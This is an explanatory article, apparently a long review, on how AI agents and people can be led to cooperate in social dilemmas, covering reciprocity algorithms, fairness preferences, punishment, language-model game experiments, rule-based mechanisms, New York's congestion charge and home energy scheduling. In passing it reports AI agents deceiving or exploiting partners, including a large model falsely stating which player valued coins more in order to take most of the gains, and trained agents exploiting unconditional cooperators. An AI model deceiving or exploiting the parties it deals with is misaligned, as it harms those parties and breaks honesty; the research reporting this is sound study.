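|---|---|---|---|
| Always pumps lightly | 30, 30 | 10, 40 | 30, 30 |
| Always pumps heavily | 40, 10 | 20, 20 | 22, 19 |
| Plays tit-for-tat | 30, 30 | 19, 22 | 30, 30 |

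If a farmer always pumps lightly, the neighbour earns 40 tonnes by cheating and 30 by holding back. Always pumping heavily is safe, but it gives up most of the gain from cooperating with a neighbour who would reciprocate. Against a neighbour who always cheats, tit-for-tat earns only one tonne less than always pumping heavily. A neighbour facing tit-for-tat earns 30 tonnes by holding back and 22 by always cheating.

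Tit-for-tat is vulnerable to mistakes. If both farmers use it and one pumps heavily by accident, the other retaliates the next season, the first retaliates the season after, and so on. Each farmer then averages 2.5 tonnes instead of 3 until another accident breaks the pattern.

### An algorithm for games without labelled moves

In Coins no single move means "cooperate", so an agent cannot simply copy its partner's last move. Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent, which they call approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), estimates how much its partner gained by departing from cooperation. It works as follows:

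1. Before play, train a selfish policy and a cooperative one by self-play, using the two reward schemes described earlier (own points and summed points).
2. Begin with the cooperative policy. Whenever the partner makes a move *a* that differs from the cooperative move *c*, estimate what it gained: d = Q(s, a) − Q(s, c). Here Q is the partner's expected total reward if it makes that move in situation s and both players cooperate afterwards. The agent estimates d by simulating many continuations of the game from each of the two moves.
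3. Add the gain to a running debit: W(t) = W(t − 1) + d(t).
4. When the debit passes a fixed threshold, find a number of turns, k, for which V(cooperate) − V(defect for k turns, then cooperate) > αW. V is the partner's expected total reward from that point on, and α is a number above 1, so the partner loses more than it gained.
5. Play the selfish policy for k turns, reset the debit to zero and return to the cooperative policy.

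The paper's main text prints the two values in step 4 in the opposite order, but its proof uses the order given here.

At the well, a neighbour gains one tonne by cheating and loses one tonne in each season when both farmers pump heavily. If α is 1.5 and the agent reacts to a single breach, it punishes for two seasons. A neighbour who always pumps heavily then harvests 4, 2 and 2 tonnes in every three seasons, which is one tonne less than the nine that restraint would bring. The agent's own farmer gets five tonnes, compared with six if the agent always pumped heavily, because the neighbour can cheat again each time the agent returns to cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising α after each punishment, which would make these chances to cheat rarer.

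They also prove a guarantee for an agent that knows all the values exactly. Let d\* be the most a partner can gain by a single departure from cooperation. If the partner would lose more than d\*/δ from permanent mutual defection, starting from any situation, it does best by cooperating whenever the agent does. The proof assumes that the partner's best reply to punishment is the selfish policy. At the well, the partner would lose 1/(1 − δ) tonnes from permanent defection and d\* is one tonne, so the condition is that δ exceeds 1/2. Grim Trigger required almost exactly the same patience, so a punishment that ends can deter cheating about as well as one that lasts forever.

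### The tournament

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the agent in Coins and in a version of Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 and the opponent loses 2. The players' combined reward is highest if neither ever scores. Agents trained on the summed reward learned to hit the ball gently back and forth, while those trained only on their own reward tried to win.

The tournament compared amTFT with permanent cooperation, permanent defection and a version of Grim Trigger. Each pair of strategies played 1,000 games, and the researchers calculated three measures:

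- Self-match is a strategy's average score when it plays against itself.
- Safety is its score against a defector, minus what a defector scores against another defector. A negative number means that the defector exploits it.
- Incentive is how much more a partner earns by always cooperating with the strategy than by always defecting.

| Strategy | Coins: self-match | Coins: safety | Coins: incentive | Pong: self-match | Pong: safety | Pong: incentive |
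|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 | −1 | −18 | −14 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 | −7 | 0 | −19 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 | −2 | −1 | 2.5 |
| Grim Trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 | −7 | 0 | −18 |

Only amTFT made cooperation the partner's better choice. In Coins, a partner earned 65 points by cooperating with it and 32 by grabbing every coin. Grim Trigger treated every unexpected move as a betrayal. Because separately trained cooperators rarely move in exactly the same way, it did no better than permanent defection. amTFT, by contrast, ignores an unexpected move that brings the partner no gain.

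The Pong figures are less certain. The paper's full table of scores implies a safety of −4 and an incentive of 0 for amTFT, not the −1 and 2.5 given in the summary. In a later test with the same trained policies, the two researchers reported −5.2 and 2.6. amTFT is therefore probably less safe in Pong than the summary suggests, and its partner has at most a small incentive to cooperate.

A fixed defector is also an easy opponent, because it does not look for weaknesses. The selfish learners described earlier were a harder test. They exploited a permanent cooperator in Coins but learned to cooperate with amTFT. When Lerer and Peysakhovich paired a learner with a permanent defector, the learner also came to grab every coin, though more slowly, because the defector left it few coins to learn from. Both players earned less than in the pairing with amTFT. The researchers could not repeat the experiment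 in Pong because their training method was unstable at the settings they needed.

### What the algorithm leaves unsolved

amTFT handles only two players. On a lake with five fishers, an agent that fishes heavily to punish one cheat also harms the three who held back.

The algorithm also defines cooperation by the players' total payoff, which would lead it to keep prices high in the lamp market. It does not decide how to split the gains, and it assumes that all cooperative policies are compatible and divide the total in the same way. In the bicycle sale, every price between €40 and €60 produces the same total, so the total gives the agents no reason to prefer one price to another. A designer can train the cooperative policy on a different goal, but a partner with another idea of fairness might then appear to be cheating.

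Finally, the agent has to see its partner's moves, know what they are worth to the partner, and run many simulations during play. The same researchers proposed a cheaper method. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, describe an agent that looks only at its own average reward and cooperates while that average is above

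(1 − λ) × (reward when both cooperate) + λ × (reward when cheated)

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient the agent is. At the well, a λ of 0.25 gives a threshold of 2.5 tonnes. After three seasons of mutual restraint and one in which the neighbour cheats, the farmer's average is exactly 2.5, so the farmer starts pumping heavily. If the neighbour holds back in the next season, the farmer harvests 4 tonnes, the average rises to 2.8, and restraint resumes. Peysakhovich and Lerer call such a gesture "giving flowers to apologize".

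In Pong, the less compute-intensive agent, which judges its partner by results, did about as well as amTFT, with a safety of −4.6 and an incentive of 3.3. In a second version of the game, a player who conceded a point lost 20 points one time in ten, instead of 2 points every time. The average loss was the same, but cheating was harder to detect from results. The results-based agent's safety fell to −12.2, and its partners earned 5.7 points more by cheating than by cooperating. amTFT, which judges moves by their expected effect, kept a safety of −3.1. An agent that judges its partner by results therefore needs cheating to show up in those results quickly.

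### Giving agents a concern for fairness

Another approach changes what the agent wants. In 2018 Edward Hughes and colleagues gave reinforcement learners a dislike of inequality, based on a model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. In the two-player version, an agent values an outcome at

own reward − a × (amount by which the other is ahead) − b × (amount by which the agent is ahead)

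At the well, cheating a restrained neighbour is then worth 4 − 3b instead of 4, so greed disappears when b is above 1/3. But holding back alone is now worth 1 − 3a instead of 1, while heavy pumping by both is still worth 2 because their payoffs are equal. Fairness therefore turns the farmers' Prisoner's Dilemma into a stag hunt with more fear than the original game.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined fairness with altruism, a direct concern for the other's reward. Their agents maximise

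(w × own^ρ + (1 − w) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where "own" and "other" are future rewards. The weight w sets how selfish the agent is, and a lower ρ makes it care more about equality. With ρ at 1 this is an ordinary weighted sum, and at the well any w below two-thirds would remove the dilemma, as the earlier calculation of the self-interest level showed.

Pairs of agents played Harvest, an apple-picking game like Commons Harvest. The rewards of all three comparison groups rose quickly during training, then fell as the agents learned to strip the map of apples. The agents with both preferences (w = 0.3) learned more slowly, but their rewards did not fall.

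| Agents' goal | Total reward per time step | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Average of both players' rewards | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Own reward | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Own reward, with a dislike of inequality | 0.43 | 0.93 |

The selfish agents shared the apples most equally because both helped strip the map. When Wei and colleagues varied altruism and concern for fairness separately, enough altruism prevented the decline, while even an extreme concern for fairness only reduced it. But the comparison is weak evidence because it used a single random seed. Agents given the average of both players' rewards also declined, which is odd because that goal is already fairly altruistic.

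Each method had ten runs in Clean Up, the river-cleaning game. Both agents did their share of the cleaning in nine runs with the combined preferences and in two with only a dislike of inequality. In the other groups, one agent always did nearly all the cleaning.

An altruistic agent values its partner's reward no matter how the partner behaves, so a selfish partner can exploit it. Wei and colleagues also report that their agents tended not to punish free-riders. Such preferences therefore suit systems in which one designer controls every agent. The traffic studies' marginal-cost rewards, which make a car count the delay it causes, can be exploited in the same way.

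### Anticipating how a partner learns

An ordinary learner adjusts its policy θ₁ to raise its reward V₁(θ₁, θ₂) as if its partner's policy θ₂ were fixed. In 2017 Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA ("learning with opponent-learning awareness"). A LOLA agent instead raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the change its partner is about to make as it learns. The agent can then take into account that defecting now teaches its partner to defect. Two LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where ordinary learners drift to defection.

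LOLA has to assume how its partner learns, and the assumption is wrong if the partner is using LOLA too. The calculation also grows with the square of the number of values in the agent's network, which rules it out for language models. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, therefore adapted a cheaper method called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage, A, is how much better it turned out than expected. Ordinary training reinforces the agent's action at time t in proportion to its own advantage, A₁(t). Advantage Alignment uses

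A₁(t) + βδ × A₂(t) × Σ δ^(t−k) A₁(k)

where A₂ is the partner's advantage, β sets the strength of the effect, and the sum runs over all earlier times k. If the agent has done well recently, the sum is positive, and training reinforces actions that help the partner. If it has done badly, training reinforces actions that hurt the partner. The agent thus learns to reciprocate.

A simpler method may produce the same result. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary reinforcement learning but varied the partners. Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies, without knowing which kind it faced. The learners learned to cooperate in a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. When they trained only against each other, or when the researchers told them whom they faced, they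 ended in mutual defection.

The researchers propose that varied partners force an agent to adapt during a game, which exposes it to extortion by a partner that cooperates just enough to take the larger share. When two agents try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation. Separate experiments supported each step, but all of them used small networks and the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that can influence a partner's learning can also use that ability solely for its own gain. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) tests language models both as exploiters and as promoters of cooperation.

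### Punishing only when it works

In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) let agents fine each other, though doing so lowers their own reward. Each agent first trains a network to predict which of another agent's moves would hurt it most. It then fines the other agent for those moves in proportion to how harmful they are. If fines have failed to reduce another agent's defections, it becomes less likely to fine that agent again.

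A public goods game shows how large the fine has to be. Each of five agents can contribute one unit to a pool, which is tripled and split equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of that unit, a loss of 0.4. If each of the other four agents would fine a non-contributor f units, contributing is the better choice when 4f is above 0.4, or f is above 0.1. In simulation, agents cooperated fully at every tested cost of punishing only when fines reached 0.3.

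In Coins, agents with this method earned a combined 24.6 points, compared with 0.01 when an untrained network chose which moves to punish. When all the agents used the method, adjusting the probability of punishment changed total scores by less than 0.2% in each of four games, because the agents soon learned to avoid fines. The adjustment mattered more against partners that always defected, because the agent gradually stopped wasting points on fining them.

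Those scores leave out what the agents spent on fines. The omission probably matters little once everyone cooperates, but it could matter a lot with stubborn partners. In the earlier experiment with o3-mini, heavy punishment left the agents worse off than if nobody had contributed. The designers also built in the rule for when to punish. A selfish agent free to choose might leave the punishing to others, which would be a second social dilemma.

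### Asking a language model to cooperate

Telling a language model to cooperate is easy, but the instruction can backfire. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, added either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish" to the prompt of five commercial models. Copies of each model then played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs stated as penalties. The table shows the cooperation rate under the cooperative prompt minus the rate under the selfish one, in percentage points.

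| Model | No penalty above 1 | Larger penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44.1 | −30.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91.1 | −67.9 |

The researchers do not know why the instruction so often had the opposite effect. The prompt described a criminal interrogation, in which "cooperative" might suggest helping the police. The Arabic and Chinese versions also asked for the highest reward, even though they listed penalties. Neither flaw explains why two models reversed direction when the same game used larger numbers.

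Other prompts work as intended. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies from four models. Cooperative strategies cooperated with each other at least 99% of the time. Against aggressive strategies from the same model, they showed the reciprocity that tit-for-tat requires, cooperating almost exactly as often as the aggressor did (for example, 29.8% against 29.7% for Claude 4.6).

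The aggressive prompt, however, largely removed cooperation in three of the four models. Even with a cooperative partner, aggressive strategies cooperated 2.5% of the time for GPT-5.4 Mini, 8.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 29.7% for Claude 4.6, compared with 62.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers therefore cannot expect a model that usually cooperates to keep doing so when its owner tells it to be aggressive.

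### Training a language model to cooperate

Developers can instead fine-tune a model, meaning train it further for a particular purpose. Ordinary fine-tuning may weaken lasting cooperation. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of open models before and after their developers trained them to follow instructions and satisfy users' preferences. Copies of each model played 200 rounds of several dilemmas. When the models could see 40 past rounds instead of 2, cooperation fell by about 1 percentage point in the original models and by about 11 in the fine-tuned ones. The original models also responded less to changes in the payoffs, so their cooperation may have been steadier partly because they were less responsive to the game in general.

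Training on a model's own score has a stronger effect. In Piche and colleagues' experiments, models from several families all became greedy in three different two-player games. The researchers then applied Advantage Alignment to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. In their most demanding game, Trust-and-Split, each player privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Neither player can see the other's hand, so they exchange messages to work out who values the coins more, and then propose how to divide them. They do best together by telling the truth and giving the coins to whoever values them more. The tournament measures from Coins, recalculated here from the reported scores, show the same pattern:

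| Training | Self-match | Safety | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | 49.9 | −10.0 | −0.7 |
| Own reward | 27.5 | 0 | −10.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | −1.3 | +7.1 |

Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gave up some of the joint gain in return for much better protection. They also exploited unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 points to the cooperators' 37.1. Results varied widely because two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play.

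In a harder test, the unfamiliar partner was a new selfish learner. It learned to cooperate with the Advantage Alignment agents, but when paired with GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to reason only briefly, it learned to take most of the gains, sometimes by falsely stating which player valued the coins more. Prompting the small model to play tit-for-tat worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in the two richer games. Advantage Alignment may not transfer easily to other models, since all three attempts to train Olmo 3 7B with Qwen's settings broke down.

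Most owners will also meet agents that nobody has trained to reciprocate. *You Only Align Once* (2026) proposes training a few "seed" agents to persuade the rest of a group to cooperate, and reports that this skill carried over to new environments without further training. It is still unknown whether a model fine-tuned to cooperate would keep doing so if its owner told it to be selfish. Developers could test this by giving the model the same selfish instruction before and after fine-tuning, each time with partners it had not met in training.

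## Changing the rules instead of the agent

An owner can tell a cooperative agent to be selfish or replace it with a selfish one. Another approach is to accept that agents will be selfish and change the rules so that each earns more by cooperating than by defecting. The water board's fine and compensation did this at the well, regardless of how much the farmers cared about each other.

Tewolde and colleagues argue in *CoopEval* for changing the rules instead of the agent. Prompting or fine-tuning an agent to cooperate works only if its user or developer wants a cooperative agent, and in a one-off dilemma any pressure to score well pushes agents towards defection. If the rules make cooperation the higher-scoring choice, the same pressure favours cooperation, and nobody has to rely on the goodwill of an agent or its owner.

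### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Tewolde and colleagues compare repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts, none of which removes any of the players' options or adds payoffs from outside. Letting the farmers talk before a single season would not be enough, because heavy pumping would still bring one tonne more.

Tit-for-tat and Grim Trigger rely on repetition. For two farmers who share the well every season, repetition makes restraint worthwhile if δ is at least 1/2.

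Reputation can replace repeated interaction when partners change. Suppose a farmer shares the well with a different neighbour each season, and everyone can look up how much others have pumped. A farmer who cheats gains 1 tonne now, but later neighbours respond by pumping heavily, so the farmer harvests 2 tonnes a season instead of 3. The threshold for δ is again 1/2.

The record also has to show why a farmer pumped heavily. Otherwise, a farmer who did so to punish a cheat will look like a cheat too. *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) describes several norms for deciding who is in good standing. The table shows a player's standing after each kind of move.

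| Norm | Cooperates with good partner | Defects on good partner | Cooperates with bad partner | Defects on bad partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |

Under image scoring, a farmer who punishes a cheat loses their own good standing, while under shunning, just being paired with a cheat is enough to lose it. Earlier research found that only a few norms keep cooperation stable. Smit and Santos add that norms can produce cooperation that is unfair to one group if they judge dealings within a group differently from dealings with outsiders.

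Mediation gives the farmers a third party that can run their pumps. The mediator announces in advance that it will pump lightly for both farmers if both delegate to it, and heavily for the one who delegates if only one does. A farmer whose neighbour delegates harvests 3 tonnes by delegating too, and at most 2 by staying out. If the neighbour stays out, the farmer does as well by delegating as by pumping heavily without the mediator, so delegating is never worse than heavy pumping.

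A contract lets the farmers agree on payments that depend on what each does. Suppose a farmer who pumps heavily must give the other 1.5 tonnes. If the neighbour pumps lightly, heavy pumping now brings 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 tonnes, and light pumping brings 3. If the neighbour pumps heavily, light pumping brings 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 tonnes, and heavy pumping brings 2, because the two payments cancel. Light pumping is therefore better whatever the neighbour does, and the same is true for any payment above one tonne. The contract takes effect only if both farmers accept it.

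### What the theorem promises

Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all four mechanisms. The theorem applies to any game with a Nash equilibrium, such as heavy pumping by both farmers, and another outcome that every player prefers, such as light pumping by both. Mediation and contracts can each support the payoffs of the better outcome in equilibrium. Repetition can do the same if δ is high enough, and reputation can if δ is high enough and the records include partners' own past partners, those partners' partners, and so on.

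The equilibrium is subgame perfect, so no player can gain by departing from the plan at any point, even after someone else has broken it. This rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out.

The proof uses a version of Grim Trigger in each case. Players aim for the better outcome and return to the original equilibrium if anyone deviates. No player gains by refusing to carry out this threat, because the original outcome is itself an equilibrium. If records show only a partner's own games, cooperation can still be a Nash equilibrium, but it may rest on threats that players would rather not carry out.

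The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, not that players will reach it. Permanent defection remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms. For example, a farmer whose neighbour will refuse every contract gains nothing by accepting one.

The theorem also covers only the players' payoffs. Both lamp shops prefer charging €60 to €40, so the kind of contract that could protect the well could also sustain a cartel if competition law did not forbid it. Tewolde and colleagues warn of this risk.

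### How language models used the rules

*CoopEval* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The prompts told all six models to maximise their own points. They played four dilemmas:

- The Prisoner's Dilemma.
- A public goods game for three players, with a multiplier of 1.5.
- A trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.
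- The Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, and if the prices differ, the player who named the lower one also takes $2 from the other. They do best together at $5, but each can gain by going a dollar lower.

With repetition and reputation, the models were told that there was an 80% chance of another round, and they could see the last three rounds. With mediation and contracts, each model proposed a mediator or contract, the models voted, and each then decided whether to use the winning proposal.

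In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The first four columns show the payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report for each dilemma, converted to this scale.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, with partners' past partners | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
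| Reputation, partner's own games only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models almost always defected, whether or not they used reasoning. GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game.

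The averages hide large differences between the dilemmas. Repetition worked nearly as well as contracts in the Prisoner's Dilemma and better in the trust game, but it did poorly in the other two. Contracts beat mediation overall almost entirely because of the public goods game. Someone choosing a mechanism for a real case should therefore look at the results for the dilemma most like it.

Reputation did worst, and it worked less well with the fuller records that the theorem calls for. Most of the models did not reach a good equilibrium, although one existed. In the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, all the models except the two versions of Gemini defected 50–100% of the time in their first round. Models also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record.

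With contracts, one good proposal is enough for the whole group. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other agents did. Mediation did less well, partly because GPT-4o and Qwen3 often failed to delegate to the winning mediator.

Each combination of models played only three times, so results for individual models are uncertain. Claude's average score under contracts, for example, was 0.56 ± 0.29. The order of the mechanisms is also less certain than the averages suggest. The gap between repetition and mediation is 0.11, which is smaller than the standard error of 0.14 for repetition. That error is large because repetition's results varied so much between dilemmas.

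A high score is not always good for outsiders. Tewolde and colleagues describe the two players in the Traveler's Dilemma as competing sellers, so "cooperation" there means keeping prices high.

### When better-scoring models take over

Users may switch from agents that earn less to ones that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a calculation from evolutionary game theory in which a model's share of the population grows when it scores above average. They began with equal shares of the six models and ran 1,000 steps.

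Without a mechanism, the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02 as models that cooperated more, such as GPT-4o, died out. The score rose from 0.59 to 0.99 under repetition and reached 1.00 under mediation and contracts. Models that kept defecting under these rules earned less, and their share of the population shrank. The researchers could not run the calculation for reputation because partners changed every round under that mechanism.

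This strongly supports changing the rules, because selection among agents destroyed cooperation without the rule changes and strengthened it with them. But the calculation reuses scores from the original matches, so it relies on the same small samples. It also assumes that the six models never change. A developer might build a new agent to exploit the rules, and Tewolde and colleagues leave testing this to future work.

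### A rule that a program learned

People or agents wrote the rules in these experiments, but a program can also learn a rule. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues tested this with human players in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024). Four people depend on a pool of 200 units. In each round a manager divides the pool among them, and each player decides how much of their share to return. Whatever they return grows by 40%, up to a limit of 200.

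If each player receives 50 units and returns 36, the pool refills and each player keeps 14 every round. A player who keeps all 50 gains an extra 36 units that round, but the pool holds only about 150 in the next.

Two simple rules fail in opposite ways. If the manager always divides the pool equally, free-riders lose no more than anyone else. If the manager divides it in proportion to what each player returned last time, a player who once returns nothing receives nothing, so they have nothing to return and are permanently excluded.

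The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate people who had played the game. They then used reinforcement learning to train a manager that maximised the total these simulated players kept. They tested the manager on 40 new groups of people over 40 rounds, and tested each of three simple rules on another 40 groups. The "mixed" rule averages equal and proportional shares. Inequality is measured by the Gini coefficient.

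| Manager's rule | Games that lasted | Lasted with all four players | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| Learned | 65% | 55% | just over 0.2 |

It is unclear from the paper whether the 55% refers to all 40 groups or only to those whose game lasted, but only the first reading gives a whole number of groups (22). Players kept about 150% more under the learned rule than under the proportional rule, which was the best of the other three.

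The learned manager usually cut off players who returned nothing for between one and five rounds, then made them a generous offer. It also shared more equally when the pool was full. Koster and colleagues turned this into a simple formula in which the weight on equal sharing is (pool/200)²². That weight is about a third when the pool holds 190 units and almost zero at 150, so the rule is nearly proportional until the pool is almost full.

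In a second experiment, players kept about as much in total under the formula as under the learned manager, and the amounts were more equal under the formula. Players later kept more in total under a retrained manager than under the formula, but they found the formula fairer and easier to understand, and preferred to play under it again. When other groups played three games in a row with the retrained manager, they kept more each time, while groups under the proportional rule kept less, so the improvement did not depend on players being new to the game.

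The manager had more power than most real authorities because it controlled everything the players could use. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) studied a less centralised setting with simulated agents instead of people. Fifty agents each shared several small pools with their neighbours in a network and tended to copy more successful neighbours. Equal sharing drove cooperation close to zero. Proportional sharing kept about half the agents cooperating, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. In networks with a few highly connected agents, a learned planner raised cooperation to nearly 100% and lowered the coefficient to about 0.3.

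That planner was trained on runs of 200 steps. When Oin and colleagues tested it on new networks for 20,000 steps, cooperation later declined in some of them. A simpler rule derived from the planner's behaviour kept working in all four types of network. The rule is based on how much the agents around a pool have and how many connections the agent at its centre has. In both studies, the learned planner was most useful as a source of ideas for a rule that people could read.

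### New York's road charge

On 5 January 2025 New York City began charging most cars $9 to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street during the day. The charge makes each driver pay for the delay their car adds for others. A single daytime price can only approximate the value of that delay, which varies by street and hour.

*The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026) uses Google Maps data to compare New York with a weighted combination of other large American cities. Speeds in the zone were 11% higher than they would have been without the charge. The gain was 15% in the first four months and 10% afterwards, probably because some drivers came back once they noticed the roads were faster.

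Traffic also sped up on roads outside the zone, since many drivers on them had been heading into it. Trips entirely outside the zone became 0.4–1.9% faster. These gains are small, but such trips are so common that they account for most of the benefit to drivers. *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (2025), an earlier version of the study, estimated that drivers gained at least $14.3 million a week in total, before counting any use of the revenue.

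Simpler measures are less consistent. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the charge, announced in *ICYMI* (2026) that 11% fewer vehicles had entered in the first year and that weekday speeds had risen by 4%. According to SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026), weekday entries from March to mid-September 2026 were a further 3.4% below the same period of 2025, yet the city's measure of yellow-taxi speeds fell to 6.5 miles per hour, its lowest on record. Comparisons over time cannot separate the effect of the charge from the effects of everything else that changed, so the comparison with other cities is better evidence.

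The further drop in entries came from cars, pickups and vans, whose entries fell by 7%, while entries by taxis and ride-hailing cars rose by 2%. Taxi passengers pay $0.75 a trip and ride-hailing passengers $1.50, so traffic may have shifted towards the vehicles with the lowest charges.

People who were not driving gained in some ways but not others. *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time* estimates that ambulance journeys near the edge of the zone became 5–6% faster. The MTA's announcement cited a study that found a 22% fall in fine-particle pollution, but Cook and colleagues found no detectable effect. The city's Health Department also concluded that the charge had made no difference to air quality (Warren, 2026, *Congestion pricing hasn’t changed much about NYC’s air quality, city report finds*).

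Manhattan began charging drivers about 70 years after the economist William Vickrey proposed the idea in the 1950s. Congress blocked one plan in 1977, the state Assembly failed to pass another in 2008, and the state paused the current one in 2024 before reviving it at $9 instead of $15. The federal government then tried to end it, and a court order has kept it in force while the case continues.

### What each approach needs

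A rule works only if someone can observe what people do and enforce the consequences. New York has cameras at every entrance to the zone, but the farmers' contract can't be enforced if neither pump has a meter. Even good enforcement covers only what the authority measures. The road charge discourages people from driving into the zone, but it doesn't reward drivers for leaving a gap that would smooth the traffic behind them.

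Mediation also needs a third party that both sides trust with their decisions, and contracts need a way to enforce payment. In the simulated fishery where agents wrote their own laws, the program enforced those laws automatically. Reputation works only if participants cannot easily change their names. If a cheat can return under a new name, others must either trust newcomers and lose to cheats or turn away honest newcomers.

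A developer can release a cooperative agent without waiting for a city, court or marketplace to change its rules. But somebody has to choose to use the agent, and in *CoopEval* selection removed the more cooperative models when no mechanism protected them. Changing the rules is therefore the better first step where one body runs the setting and can see what participants do, as a trading platform or road authority can. Designing the agent matters more where nobody controls the setting or the important behaviour is hard to measure.

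The two approaches often depend on each other. Tit-for-tat is a strategy for an agent, but it protects the agent using it only if the same partners meet repeatedly. Changing the rules leaves the bad equilibrium in place, so it helps if some agents are willing to cooperate first. In Smit and Santos's simulations, when cooperation brought only small benefits, learning agents reached fair cooperation only if some of them were cooperative from the start.

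Even a rule too weak to deter a selfish agent can reduce how considerate an agent has to be to hold back. Without a contract, an agent at the well holds back only if it values the neighbour's harvest at more than half its own. Suppose the farmers can agree on a payment of only 0.5 tonnes. Heavy pumping then gains the farmer 0.5 tonnes instead of 1 and reduces the neighbour's harvest, net of the payment, by 1.5 tonnes instead of 2, so an agent holds back if it values the neighbour's harvest at more than one-third of its own. With a payment above one tonne, even an agent that cares nothing for the neighbour holds back, so making it more considerate would not change how it pumps.

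## Whether an owner gains from a cooperative agent

A cooperative agent helps nobody if owners choose selfish ones instead. In Coins, a selfish learner came to cooperate with the tit-for-tat agent, so the tit-for-tat agent's owner would have benefited from its restraint. In Ingolstadt, some of the considerate cars lost time, and other drivers had no way to reciprocate. Whether an owner gains therefore depends largely on whether others respond to the agent's cooperation. Household electricity lies between these cases, because homes on a shared grid can see total demand and prices but not who caused them.

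### Two homes on one grid

In *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026) studied software that decides when a home runs its appliances. In their example, two homes each want to run a 5-kilowatt appliance for ten hours, starting at the same time. Electricity costs $5 per kilowatt-hour if total demand stays within 5 kilowatts, and $10 above that. Each hour of delay costs a household $30 in inconvenience. These prices are far above real ones, but they make the conflict easy to see.

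If both homes run at the preferred time, each uses 50 kilowatt-hours at $10 and pays $500. If one waits until the other has finished, both pay $250 for electricity, but the one that waits also bears $300 of inconvenience. The costs are these, with the first home's figure first:

| | Second home keeps its preferred time | Second home moves |
|---|---|---|
| First home keeps its preferred time | $500, $500 | $250, $550 |
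| First home moves | $550, $250 | $800, $800 |

When one home moves, the total falls from $1,000 to $800, but the mover pays $50 more than if it had stayed. On a single day, neither home has a reason to move. If both move to the same later time, they clash again and also bear the inconvenience. Their best joint plan is to take turns moving, which costs each an average of $400 a day.

Cooperation here means alternating, so the payoff tests have to compare whole policies. If one home alternates and the other never moves, the one that alternates pays $525 a day on average and the other pays $375. If neither ever moves, both pay $500. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, but a mild one, because never moving while a neighbour alternates saves only $25 a day compared with alternating too.

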